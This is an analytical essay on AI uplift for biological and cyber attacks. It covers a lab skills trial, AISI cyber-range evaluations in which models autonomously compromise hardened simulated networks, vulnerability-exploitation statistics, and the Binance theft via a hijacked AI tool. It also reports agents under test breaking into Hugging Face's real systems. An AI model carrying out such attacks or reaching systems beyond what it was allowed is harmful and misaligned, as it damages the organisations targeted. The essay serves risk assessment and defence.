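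In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues the opposite, drawing on interviews with people who have decades of laboratory experience. They described biology as an apprenticeship, closer to surgery or plumbing than to other sciences. The instructions may be to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the material, the amount and the equipment. Experienced people see that something is wrong before any instrument shows it. Beginners often can't tell that they have ruined a sample, or why, and this can happen at many steps in a project. A reader who had done similar work thought this was exaggerated and said that ordinary coordination and first-year university training are enough for most materials.

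The trial gives each side some support. The researchers had expected one of the core tasks to be hard because it depends on skills usually learned from a mentor, yet more than half the internet group managed it without one. Participants had only 156 hours, about four working weeks. This fits Jia and colleagues' view that people can learn basic skills quickly. But only 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, so learning some of the skills falls far short of being able to do the whole job. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work conveys things that written advice doesn't.

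Jia and colleagues' figures on students are weaker evidence, because most students learn from teachers in a working laboratory, and a secretive attacker would have neither. The size of the competition shows that young people can learn the skills, but not that they could do it alone.

Both sides think that manual techniques are learnable and that expert judgment takes years, but they disagree about whether causing serious harm requires that judgment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who isn't a laboratory biologist, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that it does. In her view, most assessments look only at how someone might design or obtain a biological agent. Turning it into a weapon takes several further stages with different skills, and trouble at any of them can ruin the earlier work. Even differences in the local water or equipment can force people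 to adapt a procedure, a skill that Jia and colleagues' table lists among the slower ones to learn. Her detailed examples are Soviet state programmes, which had larger aims than a lone attacker might have. The disagreement is hard to settle in public because a convincing demonstration that basic skills are enough would itself be dangerous.

The trial didn't test those later stages. It was easier than a real attempt because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But participants also had only eight weeks and weren't allowed to study at home or ask other people for help, which made it harder.

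### Experts, teams and automated laboratories

AI help that has a small effect for beginners could have a large effect for people who already have laboratory skills. Suppose a project requires both the right decisions and good hands-on work, and AI raises the chance of the right decisions from 50% to 90%. For a beginner with a 10% chance of doing the hands-on work well, the chance of success would rise from 5% to 9%. For a trained biologist with an 80% chance, it would rise from 40% to 72%. The same advice adds eight times as many percentage points for the biologist because good advice and practical skill are complements. A trial with 75 people in each group would usually miss the first improvement and almost certainly detect the second.

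However, a biologist who already makes the right decisions 90% of the time would gain nothing from this advice. Experts are also better at spotting an AI model's mistakes, but as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out, they still have to check its suggestions by experiment. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory, as Hall describes in the Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

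No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists with hands-on work. Righetti explains that such trials would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit. The most worrying question is also whether AI would help them do something new, which would have no established procedure or obvious definition of success. The research could itself be dangerous and would need closer oversight. He thinks researchers should start testing designs for such studies now.

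The trial measured how often a typical person succeeds alone. A group may do better, because it can divide the work and needs only one member who can do a given task. If 6% of beginners can finish the core tasks, a group of 20 has about a 70% chance of including at least one who can. But a group also has to coordinate its members and keep its secrets, and Aum Shinrikyo coordinated badly. The trial kept its participants apart, so its results don't show how AI would affect groups.

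Automated laboratories could remove much of the hands-on work. Olvera's interviewees, including the most sceptical, expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually take over manual skills that only people have now. Today's systems are built for particular projects, and experts must recalibrate them for each new procedure. Olvera also expects properly regulated laboratories to refuse dangerous work, although the rules for this don't exist yet. If robots become that general, a beginner's clumsiness will matter much less than whether the model's instructions are correct. The computer-based study, in which the models usually did better without the beginner, would then be a better guide than the laboratory trial.

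## Computer attacks: when the planner can also act

An AI agent can carry out each step of a computer attack itself by sending commands, so a computer network already resembles a fully automated laboratory. The agent needs no premises, materials or manual skill. It can usually tell within seconds whether a step has worked, whereas a beginner in the laboratory trial could lose days to a mistake before noticing it.

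The agent can also retry quickly, because copies of it can make many attempts at once. The extra attempts cost money but take no extra time. If they all fail for the same reason, the agent can often find that reason with a quick experiment, whereas a drug company may wait years for a trial result.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's weakly defended network. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that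 a newer version of the model had also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial controls.

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had no planted way in and followed many recommended security practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had compromised it in every completed run.

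| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
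| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to hold for a lot longer. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even at that rate, at least one of two independent tries would succeed 93% of the time.

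The models had a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Laboratory work slows this kind of research in chemistry and medicine, but on a computer network the models could run the experiments themselves.

### Whether the returns diminish

AISI's results also separate the effect of more computing from the effect of a better model. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on seven models released before Mythos Preview, found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing a model used during the attack, so each tenfold increase brought roughly the same gain. Returns diminished, but the researchers saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens, the largest budget they tried.

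On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. If each further tenfold increase also added about six steps, finishing the remaining 16 steps would take several hundred times the larger budget. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, so switching to the better model added about as many steps as using ten times the tokens. The comparison is rough because the steps differ in difficulty. By the AISI paper's estimate, a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole task, with about 6 of those spent on the first 22 steps.

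Small gains on separate tasks can also make a large difference to a whole attack, as the arithmetic of multi-step plans implies. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol already succeeded at 94% of one group of short tasks and 85% of another. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. The older model never solved Zero Energy and the newer one always did, although the short-task scores alone might have suggested diminishing returns. The short tasks and Zero Energy came from different organisations, so the short-task scores can't explain the whole difference.

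AISI has tried to measure how fast models are improving by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI's test set had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the set can no longer be used to measure how far above the trends they are.

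OpenAI rates the two Astra models "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model can reach this level by both devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support the rating.

### What the simulated network lacked

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so the results don't apply to the versions available to the public. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond. A mistake in setting up the range gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, which let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off one standard Windows protection for technical reasons.

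Active defenders could greatly reduce an agent's chance of success. Suppose each try has a 30% chance of succeeding, and defenders detect 20% of failures and shut the agent out for good. Each try then has a 14% chance (0.70 × 0.20) of getting the agent shut out. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or is shut out, it succeeds in 0.30/(0.30 + 0.14), or 68%, of cases. If defenders detect 80% of failures, its chance falls to 35%.

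Some evidence suggests that agents are easy to notice. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that they left warning signs when a network had defences. It also found them far from reliable over a whole attack, though the Zero Energy results have since superseded that finding. On Irregular's test of avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's range may have been easier than those targets, or AISI may have given its models more time and computing power.

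An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can get around good defences by trying many companies. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, independent attempts on 50 companies have a 92% chance of at least one success. At $168 each, they would cost $8,400. An attacker who needs one particular network, such as a power company's, can't switch targets, and defenders who have seen one attempt may be ready for the next.

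Zero Energy differed from real networks in ways that could make it harder or easier to attack. It was small and ran entirely on its own machines, while most organisations rely partly on cloud services. It had no real users to make mistakes and none of the old, neglected systems that large companies accumulate. AISI also notes that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

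AI agents have also got into real systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a METR investigation published in August. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means.

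### Many more known flaws, and a steady share exploited

Attackers often get in through vulnerabilities, flaws in software that let someone do what its makers meant to prevent. By mid-November 2026, the organisations that number these flaws had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), which uses figures from the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. But KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

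A constant share of a doubled total is a doubled number. KIberblick gives 48,150 flaws for the whole of 2025 and 100,222 for 2026 up to 13 November:

0.014 × 48,150 ≈ 670

0.014 × 100,222 ≈ 1,400

If the share is constant, attackers will exploit about 730 more flaws than they did the year before, and defenders will have to deal with all of them, even though the average flaw is no more likely to be exploited.

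Direct counts suggest a smaller rise. The US government's list of exploited flaws, which is much shorter than VulnCheck's, grew by 324 in 2026 up to 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, an increase of 45% (KBY Technologies, *CISA KEV 2026*, 2026). *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers did not favor flaws that researchers had found with AI over other flaws, and had exploited 14 of those 1,061, or 1.3%.

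These counts may be low because exploited flaws are recorded with a delay. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, had counted 57,883 recorded flaws by the end of August, so about two-fifths of the year's total by mid-November appeared in the preceding ten weeks. In the first half of the year, the median exploited flaw took 80 days from publication to reach VulnCheck's list, down from 120 in 2025. If that pattern holds, most of the flaws from those ten weeks that attackers will eventually exploit were not yet on the list. Attackers can also start exploiting a flaw long before it is listed. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that the security company Rapid7 found much shorter delays.

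Zero Day Clock avoids measuring exploited flaws as a share of recorded ones. The number of records has grown partly because more organisations may now issue them, which is unrelated to how dangerous software is. If many of the new records are for minor flaws that previously would not have been registered, the overall share could stay at 1.4% while the share of serious flaws being exploited rises.

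The number of exploited flaws also differs from the number of attacks, since one flaw can let attackers into thousands of organisations. In late November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. These gains come mainly from speed and scale, not from intelligence in the narrow sense.

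This may explain why the number of known flaws has doubled but the number on the official list of exploited flaws has not. Attackers already had more flaws than they used, so finding another adds little. They probably lacked the labour to exploit flaws across many organisations, and cheap agents can now do some of that work.

### Defenders have an execution gap too

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of the ledger after seven months. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic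 had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

The gap between findings and fixes was widening. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings. Nearly 12,000 of them had appeared since September, but only 15 fixes had appeared in that time. At that pace, fixing the 4,866 reported flaws would take more than 50 years.

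Some of the delay comes from the reports themselves. The ledger lists 1,654 findings as duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Someone has to check each report before writing a fix, and many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers, so an AI system that finds flaws ten times as fast mostly lengthens the queue of reports.

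But VulnCheck's figures make the defence look slower than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) argues that some of the criticism misreads the ledger, which leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Well-staffed projects can also work much faster. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

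Even after a fix exists, it does nothing until organisations install it. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks that AI currently helps attackers more because defenders can't use it as freely. He cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. If an attacker's agent crashes a machine, it can try another, but a hospital that let an agent change its systems without approval could lose access to patients' records. Someone therefore has to test and approve the change first.

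In April, the writer Drew Breunig proposed that if AI keeps finding more flaws the more anyone spends, the owners of a system can protect it only by spending more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Under this rule, a defender with a large enough computing budget should win. But the rule covers only finding flaws. A defender who finds every flaw first and repairs 4% of them is still exposed to the rest, and a larger computing budget won't by itself supply the maintainers needed to repair them.

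### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that American investigators attributed the theft to North Korea. Cryptocurrency consists of records on computers, so the thieves could take it without any physical act. But according to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the attackers still prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

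The preparation suggests that, besides breaking into computers, the attackers had to deceive people, keep up the deception and avoid discovery until they were ready. A run on AISI's range, by contrast, ended when the model gained control of one part of the network. The model didn't have to turn that control into money or damage, or keep it while somebody tried to take it back.

People disagree about how much AI mattered in the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal objects to calling it an AI attack. He considers the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to Binance, the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI.

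If he is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI makes attackers more capable. It is better evidence that companies create a new risk when they give AI tools access to important systems, because anyone who takes over such a tool can use that access. It also shows that people with enough time and patience can cause billions of dollars of damage without superhuman planning.

An AI system might eventually also take over the slow part. A fake job interview is a conversation, which language models do well, and one system could run hundreds of such deceptions at once. AISI's results don't show how well this would work, because its simulated network had no people to deceive.
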